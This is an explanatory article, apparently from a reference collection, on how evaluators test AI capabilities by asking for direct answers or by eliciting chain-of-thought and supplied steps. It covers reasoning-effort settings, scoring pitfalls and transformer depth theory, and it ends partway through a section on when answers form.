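# Direct and Stepwise Elicitation in the Evaluation of AI Capabilities

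## What does it mean to test a model in one pass or through steps?

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Most tasks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, come as text, such as a question to answer, a mathematics problem, or a program to repair. An evaluator can ask for the answer straight away, let the model write out its working first, or split the task into smaller questions and ask those instead. The same model often scores differently depending on which method is used, and using steps does not always raise the score.

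The text that an evaluator gives a model is called the prompt. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they produce a reply one token at a time. The model runs its network once to produce each token, then adds that token to the text it uses to produce the next one. An answer such as "Germany" may take only one or two runs, which is why people speak loosely of answering "in one pass". A model that writes several sentences before answering can use those sentences when it produces the answer.

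A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Accuracy is the proportion of items the model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards institute NIST, points out that evaluators use accuracy to estimate both how well the model does on the benchmark's items and how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider margin of error because the items are only a sample of that population.

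Around 2020, the standard way to test a language model was few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contained a few questions with their answers, followed by the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the examples so that each one showed the working as well as the answer. The model then wrote its own working, called a chain of thought, before answering. With eight such examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics word problems, up from 17.9% with ordinary examples. Researchers had been training models to write out steps since at least 2017, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, but the new method required no retraining.

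A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Adding "Let's think step by step" after each question raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, an arithmetic benchmark, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Both of those percentages describe the same model on the same items. A score therefore belongs to a model under a protocol, meaning the full procedure behind the number: the prompt, the settings, the number of attempts, any help given and the scoring rule. In symbols, S(M, P) is the share of items that model M gets right under protocol P:

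S(M, P) = (items that M gets right under P) ÷ (all items)

If the model attempts each item several times, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the attempts, for example by averaging, and that choice is part of P. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does after training to get a model to show what it can do, from rewording the prompt to providing tools. Official guidance uses the term in much the same sense.

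Seemingly minor parts of the protocol can affect scores as much as the steps do. Kojima and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and asked for the answer directly with two different closing cues. The model scored 12.7% with a cue fitted to the answer format and 54.3% with "The answer is". Step-by-step prompting gave 54.8% and 52.3% with the corresponding cues, so it raised the score by 42 points in the first case and lowered it by 2 in the second. Since guessing would get about half of such questions right, the 12.7% probably reflects replies that the scoring procedure could not parse as yes or no, and is a poor measure of what the model knew.

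### One question in four forms

The differences are easier to see with a question from *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when evaluators supply the steps: "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?"

The answer is Germany. The six founding members are Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and their two northernmost capitals are Berlin, at about 52.5 degrees north, and Amsterdam, at about 52.4. Berlin is less than 20 kilometres farther north, so a model can know all six capitals and still answer "the Netherlands".

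In a direct test, the model must answer without writing intermediate steps first. Madhwal and colleagues prompt the model to return one line with only the final answer, to give its best answer if unsure, and to keep its reasoning out of the reply. The model has to recognise that the question concerns a short list of countries, recall the list and the capitals, compare the capitals' latitudes, and name the country that the chosen capital belongs to. A correct reply does not prove that it did any of this, since a blind guess among six countries is right one time in six. Reasoning models write a chain of thought by default, so telling them to answer at once may not make the test direct.

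Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question lets the model write out its working, but the model must still supply both the plan and the facts. In Kojima and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator sends the question with that sentence, collects the model's reply, and then sends the whole text back with a closing cue such as "Therefore, the answer is". A good reply would list the six members with their capitals and narrow the choice to Berlin and Amsterdam. These steps are self-generated, so their quality depends on the model. A model might instead start from the northern end of the map and settle on Stockholm, even though Sweden joined decades later.

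Supplied steps are sub-questions or subtasks that the evaluator writes. Madhwal and colleagues split the example into three sub-questions: which countries were the founding members, what is the capital of each, and which of those capitals is the northernmost. In one version, the model receives the whole list and answers it in a single response. The model no longer has to decide how to break down the problem, but it still has to produce every fact, use the countries in its second answer and the capitals in its third, and work out that Berlin is farther north than Amsterdam. The last sub-question asks for a city, while the original question asks for a country. A model that follows the list therefore finishes with "Berlin", and the evaluator needs a scoring rule for whether to accept that answer.

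The evaluator can instead put each sub-question in a separate call, a fresh request in which the model sees none of the earlier exchange. Software inserts the previous answers into the next sub-question, so the third call contains only six cities and the question of which is the northernmost. In a final call, the model receives all the sub-questions and their answers and must answer the original question from these alone. The model now does one lookup or comparison at a time and doesn't have to plan or keep track of the steps, but it can no longer notice when an earlier answer does not fit the original question. For example, if the first call returns "West Germany", which is historically accurate, the second may return Bonn, the West German capital at the time, and the third will correctly pick Amsterdam from the list it receives.

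The division of labour looks like this:

| Form of the test | Who makes the plan | Who keeps track of earlier answers | Who provides the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | Model, without writing | Model, without writing | Model |
| Think step by step | Model, in writing | Model, in its own text | Model |
| Supplied list, one response | Evaluator | Model, in its own text | Model |
| Supplied list, separate calls | Evaluator | Evaluator's software | Model |

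The lower three rows are all stepwise tests, but they don't all give the model the same information. Asking a model to think step by step adds no information about the question. A list of sub-questions adds some, because it shows that the model should start with the founding members and finish by comparing latitudes. The last column is the same in every row. No version includes the fact that Berlin lies north of Amsterdam, so a model that has this fact wrong can fail all four.

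A fifth case is a long agent task, in which the model works through a scaffold, the software that manages its calls, tools and memory. The evaluator scores milestones, which are checkable intermediate results, such as finding the faulty file in a large program before repairing it. The evaluator may use the milestones only for scoring, or may also show them to the model as subtasks, which makes them supplied steps too.

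### Unused and latent capability

When a model scores higher through steps than in one pass, whether it is fair to say that it already had the ability depends on who wrote the steps. Two terms help distinguish these cases. Their definitions here are provisional, and other authors draw the lines differently.

An unused capability is one that the model can exercise without help but does not apply until someone asks it to work in steps. Suppose a model reliably answers "the Netherlands" in the direct test and "Germany" when told to think step by step. The model found the plan, recalled the facts and made the comparison itself, and needed only to be asked to write out the steps. Over a whole benchmark, such a model scores higher with self-generated steps than in the direct test.

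A latent capability is an ability that appears only when someone else supplies the steps or other help. Such a model fails both when it answers at once and when it writes its own steps, but correctly answers "Germany" when given the three sub-questions. It evidently has the necessary facts but has not shown that it can work out the steps to reach them. In the scores, a latent capability appears as a higher result with supplied steps than with self-generated ones.

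One item cannot establish either pattern, because a model may answer differently on different attempts and may be right by luck. The labels also depend on which protocols the evaluator has tried. For example, a capability that looked latent would turn out to have been unused if someone later found a general instruction that led the model to write the three sub-questions itself.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses "latent" more loosely, for whatever elicitation brings out. The techniques range from prompts that encourage task decomposition to external tools and groups of model instances that criticise one another. This broad sense covers both definitions above and suits an evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model by any means. It is less useful for deciding how much of the result the model produced unaided.

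Worked examples in the prompt are a borderline case, because they give no information about the particular item but show how a person would break up a problem of that type. Wei and colleagues remark that for their simplest tasks, such as tracking whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the examples already contain the full structure of the solution, and the model only has to repeat it with new names. A high score on such a task is evidence that the model can follow a demonstrated method, but weaker evidence that it would have found the method itself. The version without examples is a better test of that.

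### Two ways to misjudge a model

An evaluator who compares direct and stepwise scores can make two errors. The first is to miss an ability the model has. Someone who saw only the 17.7% on MultiArith would have concluded that text-davinci-002 could hardly do multi-step arithmetic, but adding one sentence to the prompt showed that it could. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. This error is most serious when the ability is dangerous, because a malicious user can try prompts that the evaluator did not. The AI Security Institute treats avoiding such underestimates as a priority, and it cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

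The second error is to credit the model with work that the evaluator did. In the example question, the evaluator chooses the three sub-questions, which is a substantial part of the task, and in the version with separate calls the evaluator's software also does the bookkeeping. Madhwal and colleagues also checked every list of sub-questions by hand so that no faulty plan could spoil the comparison. That makes sense for an experiment on how models execute a plan, but the resulting score describes the model together with a correct plan. A person who types the original question into a chatbot does not have that plan.

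Evaluators can also do part of the model's work in less visible ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, addresses this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance warns against underestimation but also against overfitting the elicitation, which happens when an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt on the same items that will produce the reported score. The prompt comes to reflect what the evaluator has learned about those items, and the score rises without a matching gain on new ones. The guidance therefore recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another.

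Each additional piece of help makes the evaluator less likely to overlook an ability, but makes it harder to tell whether the score reflects the model's ability or the evaluator's. Using separate items for tuning and reporting guards against overfitting, but it doesn't solve the problem of supplied steps. If the evaluator wrote a list of sub-questions for every new item, the score on those items would rise too, even though the evaluator would still be doing the planning.

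## When is an answer from a reasoning model really direct?

Direct tests were easy to set up with the few-shot prompts of 2020. The examples gave answers without working, so the first words the model produced were its answer. Models trained for conversation are harder to test this way because many of them explain their working unasked. Reasoning models put their chain of thought between special markers before the response that the user sees, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains. Some companies hide the chain of thought, so a one-word reply such as "Germany" may come after thousands of tokens of working.

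Evaluators have tried to get direct answers from reasoning models with instructions, short output limits, fixed answer formats and non-reasoning modes. The model can still reason in steps under any of these methods, and some of them also make the answer worse.

### Asking for a direct answer

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured the effect of telling a model to answer directly or to think step by step. They gave eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark of PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each model attempted every question 25 times under each of three conditions. In the direct condition, the prompt included "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." In the stepwise condition, it included "Think step by step." In the default condition, the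 researchers left out both instructions and also stopped requiring a set wording for the answer, so the default differs from the other two conditions in more than the instruction about reasoning.

For the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by between 4.4 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 points. In the default condition, many models wrote out some working. Part of the apparent gain therefore arises because the direct prompt lowered accuracy by stopping these models from doing so.

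The three reasoning models changed much less, with o3-mini gaining 2.9 points, o4-mini gaining 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3. These figures are weak evidence of how much reasoning helps such models, because the direct prompt probably did not stop them reasoning. Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type* notes that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1, which include o3-mini and o4-mini, do not support an effort setting of "none". For those two models, the study therefore compared built-in reasoning with and without a request for more.

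Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly on all 25 attempts. By this stricter measure, the step-by-step prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1 points and did not significantly change GPT-4o's, but it lowered the scores of the other three non-reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2 points even though its average accuracy rose. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 13.1 points.

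An invented example with ten questions shows how the average can rise while the number of consistently correct answers falls:

| Questions | Correct out of 25, direct | Correct out of 25, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 easy questions | 25 each | 25 each |
| 2 other easy questions | 25 each | 24 each |
| 6 hard questions | 5 each | 10 each |
| **Average accuracy** | **52%** | **63%** |
| **Questions always correct** | **4 of 10** | **2 of 10** |

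Writing out steps doubles the success rate on the hard questions, which raises the average by 11 points. It also introduces one slip on each of two easy questions, which removes both from the bottom row because that row requires all 25 attempts to be correct. A model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only a 60% chance of meeting that requirement, if the attempts are independent (0.98 to the power of 25). The rule for combining attempts can therefore decide whether writing out steps appears to help or hurt.

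### How steps get through

Newer models often write out steps even when the evaluator has turned off their built-in reasoning and told them not to. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with reasoning off or, for one model, at its minimum. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text around each answer contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts 98.8% of the time.

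With no further instruction, 5% of replies to yes-no questions contained visible reasoning, compared with 46% for multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% for open-ended mathematics. Adding "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" cut these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. An instruction can thus make a test almost entirely direct when the model only has to pick an answer, but most replies to open-ended problems still include steps.

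On those open-ended problems, the instruction also lowered average accuracy by about 15 points, while the share of replies containing only an answer rose from almost nothing to about 40%. The resulting score therefore mixes direct and stepwise answers. If the replies that kept their steps were as accurate as before, accuracy among the answer-only replies must have dropped by nearly 40 points, so answering directly may reduce accuracy by much more than the average drop.

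Reasoning models are even less likely to follow instructions about their chain of thought. In *ReasonIF* (2025), they followed instructions about their visible reply 57.3% of the time, but instructions about their reasoning only 15.6% of the time. The comparison covers six types of instruction and does not specifically test direct answering, but it gives little reason to expect that a sentence in the prompt will turn the reasoning off.

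Software enforces a short output limit, but a reasoning model's hidden text can count toward that limit, as Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains. The model may then run out of tokens before it writes any answer. Docker, whose agent software works with models from several companies, raises the limit on some of its own calls to prevent this. The problem also occurs with generous limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that on the reasoning benchmark CogniLoad, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but were often cut off before then. Even a short reply may not be direct, since a single equation may contain the step that matters.

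Evaluators can also control the form of the answer. The strictest way is to begin the model's reply for it, for example with "The answer is" and an open box, and let the model continue from there. Lei and colleagues tried this with four models. Compared with simply turning reasoning off, average accuracy fell from 84% to 75% on yes-no questions, from 78% to 60% on multiple-choice questions, and from 84% to 33% on open-ended ones. Some of this loss presumably comes from answering without working through the problem, but the format also caused trouble. Some replies had the working inside the box, some left the box empty or never closed it, and others gave an answer, reasoned about it, and then gave a different one. Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, which is the right rule for a direct test, but a model that leaves the box empty may still have had the answer.

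A gentler option is to rewrite the question so that the model only has to choose an answer. One of Lei and colleagues' items asks for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. Qwen3-32B, told to answer without reasoning, replied only "yes" when asked whether the area was 50, and only "C" when 50 was option C. When it had to produce the number, it first applied the Pythagorean theorem and solved for the width. But rewriting the question changes the task, because checking a proposed answer can be easier than finding one, and a lucky guess is more likely.

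The last method is a non-reasoning mode, which not every model has. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a developer tries to turn thinking off, while Claude Haiku 5.5 lets developers turn it off except at the two highest effort levels. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists a "minimal" level, which some models in the series support but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not, and says that even this level does not guarantee that thinking is off.

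A non-thinking mode, where one exists, removes the separate chain of thought, but the model can still write steps in its visible reply, so a "no-think" score in this literature is often a stepwise score. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model averaged about 11,400 tokens and 63% accuracy with thinking on, and about 4,100 tokens and 24% with thinking off. A judge model found reasoning in at least 92% of the non-thinking replies from three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. This is limited evidence that the models ignored the non-thinking setting, because the example prompt in the paper asks the model to "reason step by step". Even the older model used as a baseline without thinking averaged about 1,700 tokens on the same problems.

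Further training can blur the two modes even more. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three small open models only in their non-thinking mode, and studied the resulting gains in mathematics. They found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates the two modes, then pushed the trained models back along it to see how much of the gain disappeared. Across nine trained versions that had improved, they attributed 42% to 79% of the gain to thinking behaviour that the original model already had. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. A new version of a model may therefore score higher in its non-thinking mode only because it does more thinking in that mode.

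The amount of computation behind an answer can vary even when the model writes no steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, but 51% when irrelevant filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, came before the answer.

### Reasoning effort as a scale

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which turns the choice between direct and stepwise testing into a scale. OpenAI lists seven possible values, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", although each model supports only some of them. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the settings on eight models, seven of which could run at none. They used the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts at each, and GPQA Diamond, with four. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for five of the models:

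| Model | AIME, none | AIME, low | AIME, highest tested | GPQA, none | GPQA, low | GPQA, highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 64.0 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 90.0 |

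For the GPT-5.6 models, most of the gain comes between the none and low settings. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse at low than at none on both benchmarks. That could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for its AIME scores overlap (68 to 90 at none and 60 to 83 at low). It may also have worked through the problems in its visible replies when thinking was off. Sun and colleagues left room for this by allowing up to 128,000 tokens per reply and taking the final answer from the text. Such visible reasoning might also help explain why Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME at none while GPT-5.6-terra scored 7.3%. Readers can't tell from the accuracy figures whether this happened, but they could from the lengths of the visible replies.

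Effort levels also differ between models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) recorded how many reasoning tokens several models used at each level. Claude Opus 4.6's average peaked at 1,076 per trial, at max, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh. Two models compared "at high effort" may therefore be doing very different amounts of reasoning.

More reasoning effort does not always raise the score. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that returns diminish sharply beyond a moderate level, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro lost accuracy on GPQA Diamond at maximum effort. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents on computer-use tasks, raising effort from low to high significantly improved five of ten models, left four unchanged and made one worse.

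In agent tasks, even the lowest effort setting is not direct, because an agent that writes no chain of thought can still try something, read the result and try again. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low". At "none", it worked through the steps in its actions instead of in reasoning text.

Leaving the reasoning setting out of a request doesn't always turn reasoning off. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that the default differed even between models from the same company. The documentation said that thinking would be off for Claude Opus 4.8, but that Claude Sonnet 5 would decide how much to think. In Moon's main experiment, 140 of 150 calls to Claude Sonnet 5 without the setting used reasoning tokens.

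### Checking a direct run

Because neither a setting nor an instruction guarantees a direct answer, the evaluator has to inspect the outputs, including where the answer appears in each one. A model produces its tokens in order, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped to produce it. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reports that GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, sometimes gave its score first and its reasons afterwards, which made those replies direct answers in a stepwise test. In a direct test, a model may answer, explain, and then revise its answer. A scoring program that takes the last answer will then count a stepwise answer as a direct one.

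If a model has hidden reasoning, the visible reply is not enough to show whether it answered directly, so the evaluator also needs the number of tokens that came before the answer. Anthropic's models can return empty thinking blocks, and Moon points out that even a missing block may only mean that the model chose not to think on that occasion. The billed token count is more informative. In Moon's preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 AIME with about ten output tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, although the visible reply was still only a short final answer. Moon suspected that the model had seen the 2025 answers in training, so a run that passes this check can still measure memory more than mathematical ability.

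The evaluator should also count the replies from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. Such replies probably caused text-davinci-002's lowest score on StrategyQA. Moon separates wrong answers from three other failures: running out of tokens, giving no valid answer for some other reason, and a fault on the provider's side. Otherwise, a format problem can look like a lack of ability. Suppose a direct run of 100 questions yields 48 correct answers, 32 wrong ones and 20 unreadable replies. The score is 48% if the unreadable replies count as wrong and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. The true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on how many of those 20 questions the model would have answered correctly in a readable format.

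## Why can writing out steps raise a score?

In a direct test, a model has to finish its working before it produces the first token of its answer, so the design of its network limits how much working it can do. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) lists 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for Qwen2.5-32B, two open models from Alibaba.

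Within a layer, the model processes every token at once. For each token, it gathers information from the tokens before it, does some arithmetic on the result and passes it up to the next layer. This lets the model do many small calculations in parallel. But a calculation that depends on the result of another must happen in a higher layer, because within a single run information only moves up through the layers. Computer scientists call a chain of dependent calculations serial computation, and the number of layers limits how long the chain can be.

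Writing a token gets around this limit. The token carries a result from the top layer back into the text, and the model can use that result from the bottom layer up on its next run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the network's depth caps the number of serial computations in an immediate answer, and that writing T intermediate steps raises the cap to T.

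### A multiplication done both ways

Suppose the question is 347 × 288. A model that writes out its working might produce these five lines:

| Line | What the model writes | Earlier lines it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 347 × 200 = 69,400 | none |
| 2 | 347 × 80 = 27,760 | none |
| 3 | 347 × 8 = 2,776 | none |
| 4 | 69,400 + 27,760 = 97,160 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 97,160 + 2,776 = 99,936 | 3 and 4 |

Each line requires one small operation on numbers already in the text. If a line is still too hard, the model can split it further, for example by working out 347 × 8 as 2,400 + 320 + 56.

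In a direct test, the model has to begin with the first token of "99,936". Even the first digit of the answer depends on the last digit of the question, since 347 × 289 is 100,283. The network could work out the first three lines in parallel, but the additions and their carries have to happen in higher layers. A model that has not learned to fit all this into its layers may use shortcuts, such as estimating the product from 350 × 290, which is 101,500, and getting the final digit from 7 × 8. Its answer would then be about the right size and end in 6, but it would be wrong.

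Multiplication is a useful example partly because nobody has proved that a transformer must fail at it. Circuit theorists have long known that circuits can multiply numbers of any length in a fixed number of parallel rounds, provided the circuits grow with the numbers. When a model multiplies badly in one pass, the reason may be what it learned in training rather than a hard limit of its design.

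### What the theorems prove

The hard limits concern other problems, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of instructions for rearranging the cups. Following the ball is easy one instruction at a time, but no known method can do it in a fixed number of parallel rounds for lists of every length. The problem probably lies outside the complexity class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates.

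Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with ideal weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the transformer may first write a number of tokens that grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
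|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Any task like the cup game, in which a fixed set of states changes with each symbol read |
| A power of n, such as n² | With no limit on the power, exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row suggests that very short chains of thought may not help. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. A quadratic number of steps, however, is enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, which a transformer that answers at once probably cannot do.

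Li and colleagues proved a related result for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three tasks were rearrangements like those in the cup game, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit. Transformers with a few layers learned these three tasks when they wrote out steps, but without steps they needed a great many layers or could not learn them at all.

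These theorems leave a lot open about the models that people test. Most of the comparisons rest on conjectures, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Kurtulush calculated that a related theorem, which needs no conjecture, would guarantee failure for Qwen2.5-7B only if the number of tokens in the prompt were written as 1 followed by more than 10³⁴ zeros. Benchmark prompts have a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A proof that suitable weights exist also does not show that training will find them, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central challenge for the field. The theorems therefore give a good reason to expect gains from written steps on serial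 problems, but they can't predict the size of the gain on a benchmark.

### Three sources of gain

Writing out steps can raise a score by allowing the model more serial computation. Kurtulush tested for this effect by sorting benchmark items by the number of dependent operations they require. Accuracy without steps fell steadily as that number rose, while accuracy with steps stayed roughly level, as the serial explanation predicts. But items with more operations also have more intermediate results to remember, so the pattern does not show that serial computation alone is responsible.

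Writing out steps can also raise a score by keeping intermediate results in view. Once the model has written 69,400, it can look the number up instead of working it out again or holding it in its internal state. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what they have written. They gave models small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and replaced parts of a model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a different puzzle. Replacing the state at the written steps could change the final answer, but replacing it at the original question did not. Each step depended mainly on the one before it.

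Writing out steps also lets a model recall facts one at a time. In the question about the northernmost capital, a model that lists the six founding members can then recall each capital in turn instead of all at once. The evidence for this benefit is more mixed. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on two benchmarks whose questions combine several facts. On StrategyQA, 10 of 14 models improved consistently. On MuSiQue, which requires short written answers, scores did not improve overall. They suggest that the steps in questions like StrategyQA's are simple to carry out, so writing them down saves little work.

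Most chains of thought provide all three benefits at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a score. Extra tokens can also help without providing any of them. The irrelevant numbers that helped Claude Opus 4.5 held no intermediate results and did not lengthen the chain of dependent calculations, but they gave the model more positions to work in parallel. The gain was small compared with what real steps can add in mathematics.

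### Which tasks benefit

Sprague and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where step-by-step prompting helps. They began with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Even that small difference may overstate the benefit of steps, since writing them out uses more computation than answering directly.

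Published comparisons may favour tasks on which a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, and found much the same result. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, while scores on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension changed little or not at all. They found 59 statistically significant gains across the 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, 26 of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU Pro.

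Sprague and colleagues examined MMLU, an apparent exception, by splitting its questions according to whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the gain came from the group with an equals sign. The split is a useful way to find the calculations inside a mixed benchmark, but it is partly circular. A question can enter the group because the model wrote an equation, so the split shows where models calculated as well as where the questions required it.

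The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common. Kurtulush's preregistered study repeated the comparison in 2026, but its three models also date from 2024. Steps added between 54 and 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and between 0 and 4.6 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Some models had little room to improve on ARC-Challenge because they already scored above 90% without steps, perhaps because they had seen the questions in training. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points to a gain of 23.2. Kurtulush had sorted the benchmarks by the type of computation they seemed to require, but a judge model often disagreed with the labels. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the planned 0.7. The results therefore support the broad contrast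 between mathematics and recall more than any finer theory of task types.

Tests of newer models mostly show the same pattern. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of effort levels, all five models tabulated earlier gained more from reasoning on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. They still gained 8 points or more on GPQA, far more than the 0.7 points Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic, probably because many of GPQA's physics and chemistry questions involve calculation. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises another benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, as showing that extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry and formal logic, but often does little for simple factual questions. For models that read images, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that reasoning has marginal or even negative effects on tasks that mainly require perception.

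However, a task's subject is only a rough guide to whether writing out steps will help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting significantly raised scores on HiToM, a hard benchmark about what characters believe about one another's beliefs. These questions contain no equations, but they may still require serial work because the reader has to track a chain of who knows what. Conversely, in *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Gemma4-31B scored essentially the same with and without thinking on four symbolic tasks where it was already close to the maximum. The model could evidently do these tasks without a separate chain of thought. The benefit of writing out steps depends on how much of the task is work that builds on earlier steps and exceeds what the particular model can already do in one pass.

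### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues also asked which part of the work the steps improve. They divided each problem into planning (turning the question into a formal description of what to calculate) and execution (carrying out the calculation). In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says 48 people were present, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution gives 40.

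The models wrote the plans themselves, as Python programs for mathematics and as logical formulas for logic problems. Sprague and colleagues then compared three ways of getting from the plan to an answer. The model answered immediately after writing the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to software that ran the program or solved the formulas.

For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately produced only a small part of the gain. To do well, the models usually had to write out the calculation too, especially in mathematics. Using software to do the calculation worked better still in most cases. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver, useful mainly because it lets the model carry out operations and keep track of the results.

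This fits the serial account well. A program for a word problem already contains all the information needed for the answer, leaving only a sequence of dependent operations to carry out. But plans for school mathematics are short, and the study left out almost all long-horizon planning, where deciding what to do next may be the hardest part. Because the models wrote their own plans, the experiment also does not measure how much a correct plan from the evaluator would add.

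### When the answer forms

If a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, the answer should not exist inside the model before it writes them. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the model's internal activations. They can also cut a chain of thought short and make the model answer immediately. Studies from 2026 have used both methods, and the results depend heavily on the task.

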